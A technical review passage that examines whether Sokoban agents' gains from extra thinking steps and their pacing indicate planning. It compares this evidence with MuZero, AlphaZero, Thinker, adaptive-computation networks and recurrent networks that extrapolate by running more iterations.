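Guez and colleagues' control, an LSTM without the grid, did not improve with extra steps, which rules out a side effect of the procedure that helps every recurrent network. The result doesn't show why the LSTM failed to gain, because the LSTM differs from the DRC networks in both skill and the lack of a grid. Even the larger LSTM, which solved 74% of unfiltered levels, would probably solve very few medium ones, since the FAR AI ResNet solved only 18.6% of medium levels at a stage of training when it solved 87.8% of unfiltered ones. A network without a grid also has no natural way to pass information from each square to its neighbours, so it would struggle to run a local update over the board. Refinement like dead-end filling depends on local updates at least as much as planning does. Even if the missing grid were the whole explanation, the control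 would be evidence for a spatial process that improves with repetition, but would not show whether that process predicts the effects of moves.

Results from Bush and colleagues make the skill explanation look more serious. They trained two further networks for 100 million steps each, which split the same nine layers of computation per move in opposite ways:

| Network | Structure | Unfiltered levels solved | Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps |
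|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | One layer, nine ticks per move | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1) | Nine layers, one tick per move | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Five thinking steps add 45 layers of computation in both networks. DRC(9,1) gains as much as the networks in the other two studies, while DRC(1,9) gains only 0.8%, which could be sampling noise on 1,000 levels. DRC(1,9) has the grid, so the grid is not sufficient for a clear gain, and the weaker player is again the one that doesn't clearly improve. Bush and colleagues count the 0.8% as behavioural evidence of planning. That reads too much into so small a gain, although they report separate internal evidence that both networks plan. If the internal evidence is right, DRC(1,9) plans but barely passes the thinking-time test.

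The ResNet cannot take the test, but it is useful as a measure of what recurrence adds. The FAR AI version has 3.07 million weights against the DRC(3,3)'s 1.29 million, and 27 convolutional layers per move against nine. It still does worse, and the margin is much larger on the harder grades:

| Levels | ResNet | DRC(3,3), no thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Medium | 59.4% | 76.6% |
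| Hard | 26.2% | 42.8% |

The DRC can carry computation over from one move to the next, but this does not seem to give it a special advantage on levels that demand foresight. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted success on unfiltered levels against success on harder ones for many training checkpoints of the DRC and the ResNet, and both designs fell on nearly the same curve. A ResNet that does as well as a given DRC network on unfiltered levels also does about as well on harder ones. The match is only approximate. When both networks solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC 47.9%. When both solved 97.9%, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels and the DRC 66.6%.

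This finding is evidence against the view that the thinking-time gain reveals a capacity for planning that networks without memory lack. If it did, the DRC should outperform the ResNet on the levels where planning matters most, after allowing for its general skill, and it mostly doesn't. Either the ResNet also plans, within a single pass, or both networks rely on something less than planning. In both cases, the ability to use extra time is a poor guide to which networks plan.

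### Bigger boards and a hard limit

All the levels so far come from the generator that produced the training levels. In their revised paper, the FAR AI researchers also ran DRC(3,3) on 23 collections of levels, 1,164 in all, from a website by Borgar Porsteinsson. Many are larger than 10 × 10 or have more than four boxes. The group tried thinking times from 2 to 128 steps, doubling each time. A selection of the results:

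| Collection | Number of levels | Solved with no thinking steps | Best result | Steps at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 |
| Yoshio Automatic | 52 | 28.8% | 36.5% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The network improved on 11 of the 23 collections, in most cases within two to four steps. These gains look similar in size to those on medium levels, but they are weaker evidence because the "best result" is the highest of eight settings and the collections are small. The gains on Dimitri & Yorick, Simple Sokoban and Yoshio Automatic are four levels each.

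Results varied more on individual levels. The network solved one level only with 32 or more thinking steps and another only with 128, both far more than the six at which success on medium levels peaked. It solved a third with 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. The success that required 128 steps is hard to explain as memory filling up at the start of a level. It could be chance, though, since extra steps also turned success into failure on the third level.

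The limit of the network's strategy is clearest in the zig-zag levels. In these levels, the agent has to move boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, and the researchers could add lanes to make the board as large as they liked. The network solved levels up to 15 × 15, with five lanes. It failed on all the larger ones, where it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route.

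A shortage of computation is unlikely to be the reason. If each of the five lanes in the 15 × 15 level runs the full height of the board, the route is about 70 squares long. At nine squares per move, information could travel that far in about eight moves, or one or two more if the route is slightly longer. The network makes more moves than that while pushing a single box through the first lanes, and it keeps computing throughout. Given enough iterations, either value spreading or dead-end filling would handle a corridor of any length. Guez and colleagues described their networks' strategy as scalable, and a few extra steps do help on ordinary levels, but here the strategy fails beyond a certain board size.

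### Planning against its rivals

These experiments are fairly good evidence against explanations that involve no useful sequential computation. The FAR AI network kept improving up to six thinking steps, or 18 ticks, and needed more steps for levels with longer solutions. If waiting only let an empty memory reach its normal state, the gain should be complete after a step or two and should not depend on the level. The empty memory may still account for part of the gain. DRC(9,1) makes its first move after one tick, before its top layer has sent anything back to the bottom one, and it gains far more than DRC(1,9), which runs nine ticks before its first move. Changed time limits do not explain the level that thinking steps rescued in the case study, because without those steps the network made a fatal push almost immediately.

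Nearly all of the evidence is consistent with refinement without prediction. The link with solution length is expected of any process that extends routes a few squares at a time. The levels that the network fails only when made to wait are evidence against an exact algorithm of either kind, because neither value spreading nor dead-end filling ever loses a solution by running longer. The zig-zag failures are also evidence against an exact algorithm. Both suggest that the network learned something approximate, but an approximate planner and an approximate refiner would give similar results here.

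The best behavioural sign of planning is that the agent delays its early pushes. To hold back a push because it would strand another box, an agent apparently has to take into account what the push would do. But the delay could also arise without planning. The extra ticks might only complete a route for every box, while training has separately taught the network a rule about order, such as placing first the box whose route passes through the tightest spot. This rule would pick the wrong box when the routes are incomplete and the right one when they are complete, without the network ever comparing the outcomes of two possible pushes. Success rates on ordinary Sokoban levels cannot distinguish this account from planning, because pushes work the same way in every training and test level, so a learned habit works as well as a prediction.

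## Agents that pace to gain computing time

The Sokoban agent also delays on its own. In the level that forced thinking sped up, it first walked back and forth without touching a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing. They detect it by looking for cycles, which are runs of moves that end with the player and every box back where they started. The shortest cycle is a step left followed by a step right. A cycle leaves the puzzle unchanged, but the network runs three ticks per move, so its hidden state changes. The agent has no "do nothing" action, so walking in a cycle is the obvious way for it to wait.

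### When a cycle is worth its cost

If pacing were free, it would mean little, because training would have no reason to remove it. In the FAR AI setup, the agent pays for it with the penalty of 0.1 per move and the 3% discount on later reward. Let V₀ be the return that the agent can expect if it starts on the level now, and V_k the return that it can expect from the same position after k moves of pacing. The cycle pays if

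0.97^k · V_k − 0.1 · (1 − 0.97^k) / 0.03 > V₀.

The first term is the later return, shrunk by the delay, and the second adds up the penalties paid on the way.

In an invented level, good play puts the boxes on their targets at moves 8, 15, 22 and 30, for a discounted return of about 4.5. If the agent blocks the last box and wanders until time runs out at move 105, the return is about −1.2. Suppose the agent has an even chance of solving the level if it starts immediately. A two-move cycle increases the expected return if it raises that chance above about 55%, and a four-move cycle does so if it raises the chance above about 61%. If the chance of solving the level by starting immediately is already over 84%, a four-move cycle can't increase the expected return unless it also shortens the solution.

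Pacing therefore lowers the agent's reward on the easy levels that make up most of the training set, but it can raise it on hard ones. If cycles remain after two billion steps of training, either they increase the agent's net reward or training has failed to remove them.

### When the agent paces, and what happens if it needn't

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, after removing redundant ones that passed through the same positions. If they used all 50,000 levels, that is about 27 cycles per 100 levels, so the agent doesn't pace on most of them. Most of the cycles start within the first five moves, when the network has had the least time to compute and no box has moved.

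If the agent paces to gain computing time, giving it extra time should stop the pacing. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. In DRC(1,1), a smaller network, extra steps removed about 60%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that this network walks in more cycles by accident.

A second experiment covered cycles anywhere in a level. Wherever the agent had walked in a cycle of N moves, the group replaced the cycle with N thinking steps and let the agent play on. In 82% of cases, the agent started no new cycle during the next N moves. It then went through the same positions as it had after its own cycle, for at least 30 moves, in at least 60% of levels. Thirty moves are enough to solve half of the unfiltered training levels.

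The 82% is hard to interpret alone. The group picked these moments because the agent had paced there, so the comparison figure is 100%, but almost any change to the hidden state might stop the pacing. The matching moves are more specific evidence, indicating that N moves of walking and N steps of standing still leave the network in states that lead to the same play, so the walking contributed little. Some moves would match anyway, because many levels have one sensible solution. Six forced steps at the start of a level also altered the hidden state, yet they left the reward unchanged on half of all medium levels.

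In the group's announcement, *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) went further, writing that the disappearance of the cycles "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan". The experiments support a weaker claim, that a cycle can serve as computing time. They are fairly good evidence for the computation claim, since the agent is penalized for the time it takes. They don't test the prediction claim, because pacing could be worthwhile for any procedure that improves with repetition. For example, an agent that solved mazes by dead-end filling, and received a small penalty per move, would do well to walk up and down while it filled in the dead ends.

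### The state of the plan when a cycle begins

In the revised version of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked at what the network represents while the agent paces. They used a linear probe for the boxes' future pushes to compare moves in cycles with moves at matching times in levels where the agent was not pacing.

| | In cycles | At matched steps without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's F1 score at the start | 51% | 68% |
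| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

(An appendix gives 1.40 and 0.84 points for the gain per step on medium levels, which is nearly the same ratio.)

The first row is the most useful. It shows that the agent tends to pace when its activations contain less information about the pushes it will eventually make. Extra time should help most at those moments, so that is when a well-trained agent would pace.

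The other two rows don't show that the network computes harder during a cycle, because a plan that starts out worse has more room to improve. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score is 49 points short of perfect, and the gain of 0.96 points is 2.0% of that gap. At the matched steps, the score is 32 points short, and the gain of 0.60 points is 1.9%. Relative to the gap, the plan improves at about the same rate whether or not the agent is pacing. This fits the network's design, which runs three ticks per move whatever the move is. Pacing gives the network more ticks before the first push, and each tick probably improves the plan about as much as it would have otherwise.

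The same figures are also consistent with indecision. An agent that has not settled on a plan still has to output a move, so it may set off in one direction and turn back as its hidden state develops. In that case, training never favoured pacing for the computing time it provides. Such an agent would also pace early, pace when its plan is poor, and stop pacing when given extra time.

### Making it cheaper to wait

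Giving the agent a way to stand still helps to separate the two accounts. An agent that paces to gain time should prefer standing still to walking if it carries a lower penalty, while an undecided agent has no particular use for it. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues retrained the network with a no-op, an action that does nothing, at a lower penalty than a move. No-ops replaced cycles, and the total number of steps the agent spent on the two stayed about constant. The share of levels it solved fell from 70% to 60%.

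The computing-time account predicts this replacement, which is the best evidence in this group of experiments that training favours the delay itself. The rest of the result is harder to explain. A smaller penalty for waiting should make the agent wait more, unless it was already taking all the time that was useful to it. If it spent as much time as before, it is not obvious why it solved fewer levels.

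One possible reason is that a no-op with a small penalty is attractive for reasons unrelated to computing. An agent that has trapped a box loses least by standing still until time runs out, and an agent that expects to fail may do better not to try. Hanna and Corrado exclude negative rewards from their theory of thinking agents for a similar reason, because an agent that faces only penalties would take thought actions just to delay them. The original Sokoban setup mostly avoids this problem because a move in a cycle carries the same penalty as any other move. Reducing the penalty for waiting brings the problem back, so the agent may be idling during some of the no-ops.

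### Cycles that serve no purpose

At least some cycles are plainly accidents. The FAR AI researchers built a level with a single box next to its target and two equally good paths for the player. The agent took three steps along the right-hand path, walked back to the start and went left. The agent had nothing to work out, and the detour added six moves.

In one training level, the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes the first box on, pushes it off to make room for the second, and keeps swapping them until the episode ends. It gets as much computing time as the episode allows but never uses the other target. The group reports that this kind of failure is rare.

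They also trained a probe to detect from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of 31.0%, against 12.8% for a rule that always answers yes, and they concluded that the network does not represent whether it is pacing. That tells against a distinct "waiting mode" that the network switches on. But the probes' training data left out the first five steps of every level, which is where most cycles start, so the result says little about the cycles that matter most. (The 12.8% also gives a rough idea of how common pacing is after that point. A rule that always answers yes has perfect recall, so its precision must be about 7%, which means that the agent was in a cycle on about 7% of those steps.)

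Training probably rewarded the Sokoban agent for taking more time on some levels. A minority of its cycles, perhaps a quarter of the early ones, probably have another cause. The quarter is a guess based on the cycles that remained after six thinking steps, and some of those might disappear with more steps.

### Networks that learn when to stop computing

Other researchers have given networks direct control over how long they compute, and their results show how little such control implies about planning. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its state several times for each input. After each update, an extra unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Training minimises

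L + τP,

where L is the prediction error, P is approximately the total number of updates, and τ is the price of an update. This is the same trade that the Sokoban agent faces, with τ in the role of the step penalty.

On one task, the network received up to 64 ones and minus ones and had to judge whether the number of ones was odd. With a single update per input, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could choose its number of updates, with a penalty on computing time of 0.03 or less, the average error was under 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of updates grew about linearly with the number of digits. On an addition task, the most efficient networks took roughly one more update for each extra digit. When predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the network took more updates at the spaces between words, and more still at commas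 and full stops. It took no extra updates on random ID numbers, where more computation could not have helped.

So these networks took longer on harder problems and performed better as a result. Their tasks had no environment or actions, so the networks had no consequences of actions to predict. The same pattern in the Sokoban agent's pacing would therefore not be enough to make it a planner. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) later introduced another method for learning how many steps to take, which also succeeded on extrapolation tests where ordinary networks failed.

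Graves found that the networks' behaviour was very sensitive to τ, and the right value was not obvious. He also tried penalising the expected number of updates instead of the total. The networks then learned to place nearly all of their stopping probability on the first update, keep computing anyway, and make the last state so large that it dominated the result. The penalty therefore covered only about one update, though the networks used many. Similarly, changing the penalty for waiting in the no-op experiment may also have changed what the agent waited for.

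Hanna and Corrado's thinking agents are closer to the Sokoban agent, since they act in a world and choose between a thought and a move. Under their theory, an agent should take another thought only while it raises the expected return by enough to make up for one more step of delay. With the FAR AI penalty and discount, an agent that expects a return of 3 would need each step of pacing to add about 0.2 to that return.

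In another experiment, ordinary actions served as thoughts. On a 5 × 5 grid, a network first learned to imitate a demonstrator that output the letter A and then walked to the lower right corner, or output B and walked to the upper left. The letters had no effect on the grid. The network then learned a new task by reinforcement learning, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, with a reward only at the end. It learned this much faster if it could output letters. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and later settled at about 15%. The trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

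A pretrained network without access to the letters also began to learn the task, but more slowly, which surprised the researchers. They found that its own moves could trigger the same habits as the letters. After two or three moves down, for example, it tended to continue to the lower right corner. Moves can therefore be useful solely because they change the agent's internal state, as pacing seems to be. In this case, the moves switched the agent from one stored habit to another, without any forecast of where they would lead.

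In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a network the option of sampling imagined sequences of actions from its own policy before it moved. In a navigation task, the network learned to do this when the benefit was worth the time. Its pauses count as decision-time planning because the researchers built in the ability to imagine action sequences. The Sokoban agent was not given this ability, so researchers have to examine what happens inside it during a pause before they can call the pause planning.

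### Why a good pacer gains less from the test

Pacing can shrink the thinking-time gain. Suppose that, out of 100 levels, an agent can solve 60 without extra time, 20 more with it, and the other 20 not at all. Early in training it never paces, so forced thinking steps raise its score from 60 to 80, a gain of 20 points. Later it learns to pace on 15 of the 20 levels that need extra time. It now solves 75 levels without forced steps and 80 with them, so the gain drops to 5 points. If it learned to pace on all 20, the gain would be zero, the same as for an agent that cannot use extra time.

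Success rates do not distinguish these two agents, but reward and the number of early cycles do. Forced steps do not reduce reward as pacing does, so even a perfect pacer would earn more reward after a forced wait, and its early cycles would disappear. When forced to wait, the FAR AI network earned more reward on about a quarter of the medium levels that it already solved, and it lost three quarters of its early cycles.

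This also suggests a way to test the group's guess that the gain on medium levels shrank because the network got better at knowing when to pace. An experimenter could take the levels that the network solved only with forced steps at 100 million training steps, and run the finished network on them without forced steps. The finished network should pace before solving many of these levels if the guess is right, but solve them without pacing if it has just become a better player.

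## Planners with a known model given more search time

The Sokoban experiments can't show how reliable the thinking-time test is, because nobody knows independently of the test whether those agents plan. Experiments on agents known to consult a model when they choose a move can show how often the test detects planning. Two of the best known are DeepMind's MuZero, which learns its model, and its predecessor AlphaZero, which has the rules of its games programmed in. An experimenter can lengthen or shorten the search that either program runs before each move without retraining it.

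### Monte Carlo tree search

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures with the current position at its root. A neural network guides the search. For any position, it gives each move a prior probability, which reflects how promising the move looks at first sight, and it gives the position a value, which estimates the eventual result. The search then repeats a cycle called a simulation:

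1. Selection: start at the root and follow the highest-scoring move at each position until reaching a move that the search has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: use the model to work out where that move leads, add the new position to the tree, and have the network evaluate it.
3. Backup: carry the new value back to the root, updating the average value and the visit count of every move along the path.

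After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits or picks a move at random in proportion to the visits. More time means more simulations per move, so the tree grows wider and deeper. The version in MuZero, as described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, scores a move a almost exactly as

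Q(a) + 1.25 · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) is the prior, n(a) is the number of visits to this move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position.

In an invented position with two moves, the prior is 0.8 for move a and 0.2 for move b, but every simulation through a returns 0.4 and every simulation through b returns 0.6. If untried moves count as zero, the search spends its first nine simulations on a and tries b on the tenth. After 25 simulations, it has visited a 15 times and b 10 times. The counts are equal after about 50 simulations, and after 100 b leads by roughly 60 to 40. A program that plays the most visited move therefore plays a after 25 simulations and b after 100. If the priors had been swapped, it would have played b in both cases, and the extra time would not have changed its move.

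Both programs train their network to match the search's visit proportions, so its priors gradually shift toward the moves that the search would have chosen.

In the expansion step, AlphaZero applies the rules of the game, while MuZero uses a learned function. MuZero turns its observations into a block of numbers, and the function predicts the next block and the immediate reward from this block and a hypothetical action. Training only requires the numbers to produce accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, so they don't have to resemble a board.

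### Longer searches in board games and Atari

Researchers usually measure strength in board games with Elo ratings. A player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of games, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) plotted AlphaZero's rating in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) against its thinking time per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish and Elmo, the conventional engines that had recently won the computer championships in those games, even though it examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

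In chess, frequent draws can also make the gain from a stronger search look smaller than it is. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 72 of the 100 games in their match, and the researchers note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale.

Schrittwieser and colleagues repeated the measurement with a learned model. They trained MuZero to play Go with 800 simulations per move, or about 0.1 seconds, and then gave it up to 10 seconds per move. It kept improving, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. The same algorithm gained much less from extra search on 57 Atari games. After training with 50 simulations per move, its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first choice.

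The researchers offer two explanations: the learned model is less accurate for Atari than for Go, and the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. MuZero consults a model before every move in both Go and Atari, but the thinking-time test would detect this easily in Go and barely in Atari.

These programs are now several years old. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes search with a learned model as a historically important branch of the field and lists later work that extends MuZero's approach to random environments, complex action spaces and learning from fixed datasets.

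### MuZero without its search

MuZero uses search to produce its network's training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks, mostly with ten training runs per task. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

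A version that looked only one step ahead in training and never used the full search had a median score of 46.7%. The median was 90.3% with the full search in training but none at test time. Search at test time therefore added only about ten points, and most of the benefit of planning was already in what the network had learned during training.

They also varied the number of simulations at test time, up to 625, on seven of the tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between simulations and reward, which is 1 if reward always rises with more simulations and −1 if it always falls. The last column shows the results with the environment's own simulator in place of MuZero's learned model.

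| Task | Score without test-time search | More simulations, learned model | More simulations, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 33% | Rises (0.77) | Rises (0.82) |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 56% | Not in this experiment | Not in this experiment |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 88% | No clear effect (0.32) | Rises (0.48) |
| Sokoban | 88% | Rises (0.72) | Rises (0.95) |
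| Ms. Pacman | 93% | No clear effect (−0.23) | Rises (0.97) |
| Cheetah (running) | 95% | No clear effect (0.25) | Rises (0.76) |
| Minipacman | 97% | Falls (−0.39) | Rises (0.46) |
| Hero | 100% | No clear effect (−0.12) | No clear effect (0.08) |

With its learned model, MuZero clearly benefits from more simulations on two of the seven tasks. With the simulator, it benefits on six. (The simulator flatters it in Ms. Pacman, where it gives away when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't see on the screen.)

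Even these figures overstate the benefit of extra search compared with the thinking-time test. A DRC agent with no thinking steps still runs its usual ticks, so the equivalent test for MuZero starts from its normal search and adds more. From that baseline, going to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points. With the true simulator, larger searches raised it by only about 2 points.

### Habits that already contain the search

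The most precise measurement of the trade-off between habits and search comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect their own sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. He trained all the networks with 64-node searches, then tested some of the 9 × 9 snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

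Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so larger searches could improve play substantially, but only along part of the curve. Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node. If a network needs a search of 450 nodes to reach some rating, a network of the same size with ten times the training would need about 30 nodes, and one with a hundred times the training would need about 2.

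So two copies of one planner can gain very different amounts from extra time just because one trained for longer. The gain measures how much the search still has to correct in the network's first choice. Jones was surprised by the rate at which test-time compute could replace training compute, since he had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper. His explanation is that a search at test time only has to improve play in one position, whereas training has to improve it across all of them.

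Jones also noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same is true in a game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. A smooth improvement with compute is weak evidence about how a program chooses its moves, because a game of pure chance can produce one too.

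### Errors that grow with the search

MuZero learned to predict only five steps ahead, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors accumulating over longer lines of play explain the drop at 625 simulations. They tested agents in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, on mazes not used in training. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. With the true simulator, scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations.

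A perfect model did not prevent the decline because the network's value estimates also contain errors. This was clearest when the researchers replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every move in turn and ignores the priors. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even with the true simulator. Their version of Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search evaluate the five possible next positions. Choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the network's first choice, probably because the network had learned reliable values only for the kinds of positions its own play reaches.

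*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports the same weakness in the learned model, which becomes less accurate for ways of playing unlike those that produced its training data. The researchers compared searches guided by the network's priors with searches that treated all moves as equally promising. Additional simulations quickly made up for the missing priors with the true model, but not with the learned one. The priors seem to do more than save time, perhaps by keeping the search among moves for which the model is accurate. An agent could therefore have a usable model and plan with it, but play worse if it plans for longer than it did in training.

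Extra search can also fail to help for a simpler reason, as in Hero. More search was not useful there with either the learned model or the simulator, so looking ahead when choosing an action seems to bring little benefit on this task, at least for a trained network.

### Thinker, an agent that learns to search

In AlphaZero and MuZero, programmers wrote the search procedure. If a DRC agent has a model, it had to learn both the model and how to use it. The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) falls between these cases, with a separate learned model but no fixed search procedure. Before each real move, it takes 19 imagined steps. At each step, it chooses an action, receives the model's prediction of the result, and decides whether to continue from there or return to the real position. It has to return after five steps in a row. Only real moves earn reward, and the agent can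 ignore the model.

After 50 million frames of training, Thinker solved 95% of Sokoban levels, compared with 93% for the published DRC agent at the same point and 57% for the same training algorithm without the model. The agent, trained with 20 steps per move (19 imagined and one real), was then tested with different numbers of steps. It did significantly better with planning than its base policy did without any, so it passes a version of the thinking-time test.

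Extra steps soon stopped helping, though. Agents that trained and played with 10 steps per move did as well as those with 20, whereas earlier researchers needed about 2,000 simulations per move for Monte Carlo tree search to play Sokoban well. Two planners can therefore stop benefiting from extra time at very different points in the same game, so an experimenter who doesn't know how much a system normally plans can't tell in advance which amounts of extra time might produce a gain.

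On the Atari games, Thinker's median score was 261% of a human tester's, compared with 102% without the model, but in some games it had no advantage. In Q\*bert, for example, the agent chooses which box to jump to only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan contains only one real decision.

Thinker's imagined moves are better evidence of prediction than its gain. The researchers saw the agent imagine pushing different boxes towards targets before it made a real move. It also learned to abandon an imagined line of play once that line reached a position it could not undo.

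### A tree search on the hard Sokoban levels

Guez and colleagues compared one of their own networks with a conventional search. The network, DRC(9,1), was trained on medium levels and solved 80% of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes. Levin Tree Search, which uses a policy's probabilities to decide which positions to examine next, solved 94% in 10 hours using probabilities from the much smaller DRC(1,1). If both runs covered all 3,332 hard levels, the network averaged less than 0.9 seconds per level and the search averaged about 11 seconds.

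The search left 6% of the levels unsolved and the network left 20%, even though the search used a weaker network. The search can make a fatal push in simulation, go back and try another, an advantage that a DRC agent can't gain by waiting once it has started to push. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the two systems use different networks and only the search has the rules. But it does show what planning with a correct model can achieve on a set of levels of which the FAR AI network solved fewer than half without extra steps.

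### Reading the test on a system whose insides are unknown

The MuZero results give a rough check on the made-up figure that 80% of planners show a gain. If a clear rise with more simulations counts as a gain, 2 of 7 tasks showed one with the learned model and 6 of 7 with the simulator. Seven tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that it depends heavily on the model's accuracy and on the game.

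Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that an agent plans, and the agent then gains nothing from extra time. If planners gain only 2 times in 7, the probability can't fall below 23%, even if non-planners never gain. If planners gain 6 times in 7, it could fall to 6%. A missing gain in an Atari game should therefore be treated as weak evidence against planning. In Sokoban or Go it is stronger evidence, provided the agent is not already close to perfect and its training has not made the extra time redundant.

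The size of a gain is also a poor guide to whether an agent plans. Test-time search raised MuZero's success rate from 85% to 97% in Sokoban and its win rate from 40% to 72% in Go, but didn't help it in Hero, although it planned in the same way each time. The DRC networks' gain of about five points is well within the range for a planner. But every agent in these experiments has a model, so the experiments can't show how often an agent without one would gain as much.

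An experimenter can replace MuZero's learned model with the true simulator. With this change, additional search clearly helped on four more tasks, which is good evidence that the gain depends on the quality of the predictions. A DRC agent has no separate model to replace, so the same experiment would first require finding the part of the network that makes the predictions, if there is one.

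## Networks that gain from more iterations without a model of actions

The more often systems that don't plan gain from extra time, the less such a gain reveals about planning. Since 2021, researchers have built networks that keep improving when they run for longer, including some that work on problems involving no actions. Their gains are often far larger than the Sokoban agents' five points.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) began this work in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* with weight-tied recurrent networks. These networks apply one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, so an experimenter can deepen them after training by repeating the block more times. The researchers used a block of four convolutional layers, trained each network on easy problems with a fixed number of iterations, and then tested it on harder problems with more iterations.

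### Sums of bits, mazes and chess puzzles

Their simplest problem was the prefix sum. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1 0 0 1 0 1 gives 1 1 1 0 0 1. Like the odd-or-even task that Graves used, this problem has no actions whose effects a network could predict.

The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits. Recurrent networks running 11 iterations solved 35% of 40-bit strings, and feed-forward networks of the same depth, whose layers have separate weights, solved 23%. With more iterations, the recurrent networks solved over 90%. The feed-forward networks never solved more than 53%, even with as many as 528 layers.

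Longer strings need more iterations partly because the last output bit depends on the first input bit, and information moves only about four positions per iteration. Distance also limits a DRC network on a Sokoban board. But distance isn't the whole explanation, because feed-forward networks with the same reach did much worse. The recurrent network's answers settled from the start of the string towards the end, much as they would for a person working from left to right.

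In the maze problem, the network receives a picture of a maze and returns a picture with the route marked. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% when given five more iterations. In the chess problem, the network marks the best move in a puzzle from the website Lichess. It was trained on 600,000 easy puzzles and tested on harder ones, where extra iterations helped only modestly.

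### Overthinking and its remedies

These gains did not last. One maze network produced the correct route at its seventh iteration, kept it through the eighth, and then got a few pixels wrong. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) called this overthinking and proposed two remedies.

The first, called recall, feeds the problem in again at every iteration. The update changes from φ_new = r(φ_old) to φ_new = r(φ_old, x), where φ is the network's internal state, *x* the problem and *r* the repeated block, so the network always has access to the problem even as its state drifts.

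The other remedy, progressive loss, changes the training. The procedure runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the resulting state as a fresh start, runs it for another random number, and adjusts the weights according to the errors in the final answer. The network can't rely on how many iterations have passed, so it has to learn an update that improves whatever state it is given. The table shows the best accuracy each version reached on problems harder than those it trained on.

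| Network | 512-bit strings (trained on 32 bits) | 59 × 59 mazes (trained on 9 × 9) | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, neither remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

The network with both remedies had trained with at most 30 iterations and needed nearly 1,000 for the 59 × 59 mazes. It solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the others had a single wrong pixel. It also solved an 801 × 801 maze, about 7,900 times the area of its training mazes, in 20,000 iterations. (One caption gives 10,000, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers fits 20,000.)

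The remedies made far less difference on chess than on the bit strings. Prediction should matter most in chess, because a good move depends on the opponent's reply, while the bit strings involve no actions. The comparison is rough, because the chessboard's size is fixed and the difficulty ratings come from human players, but it does not support the idea that a large gain is a sign of prediction.

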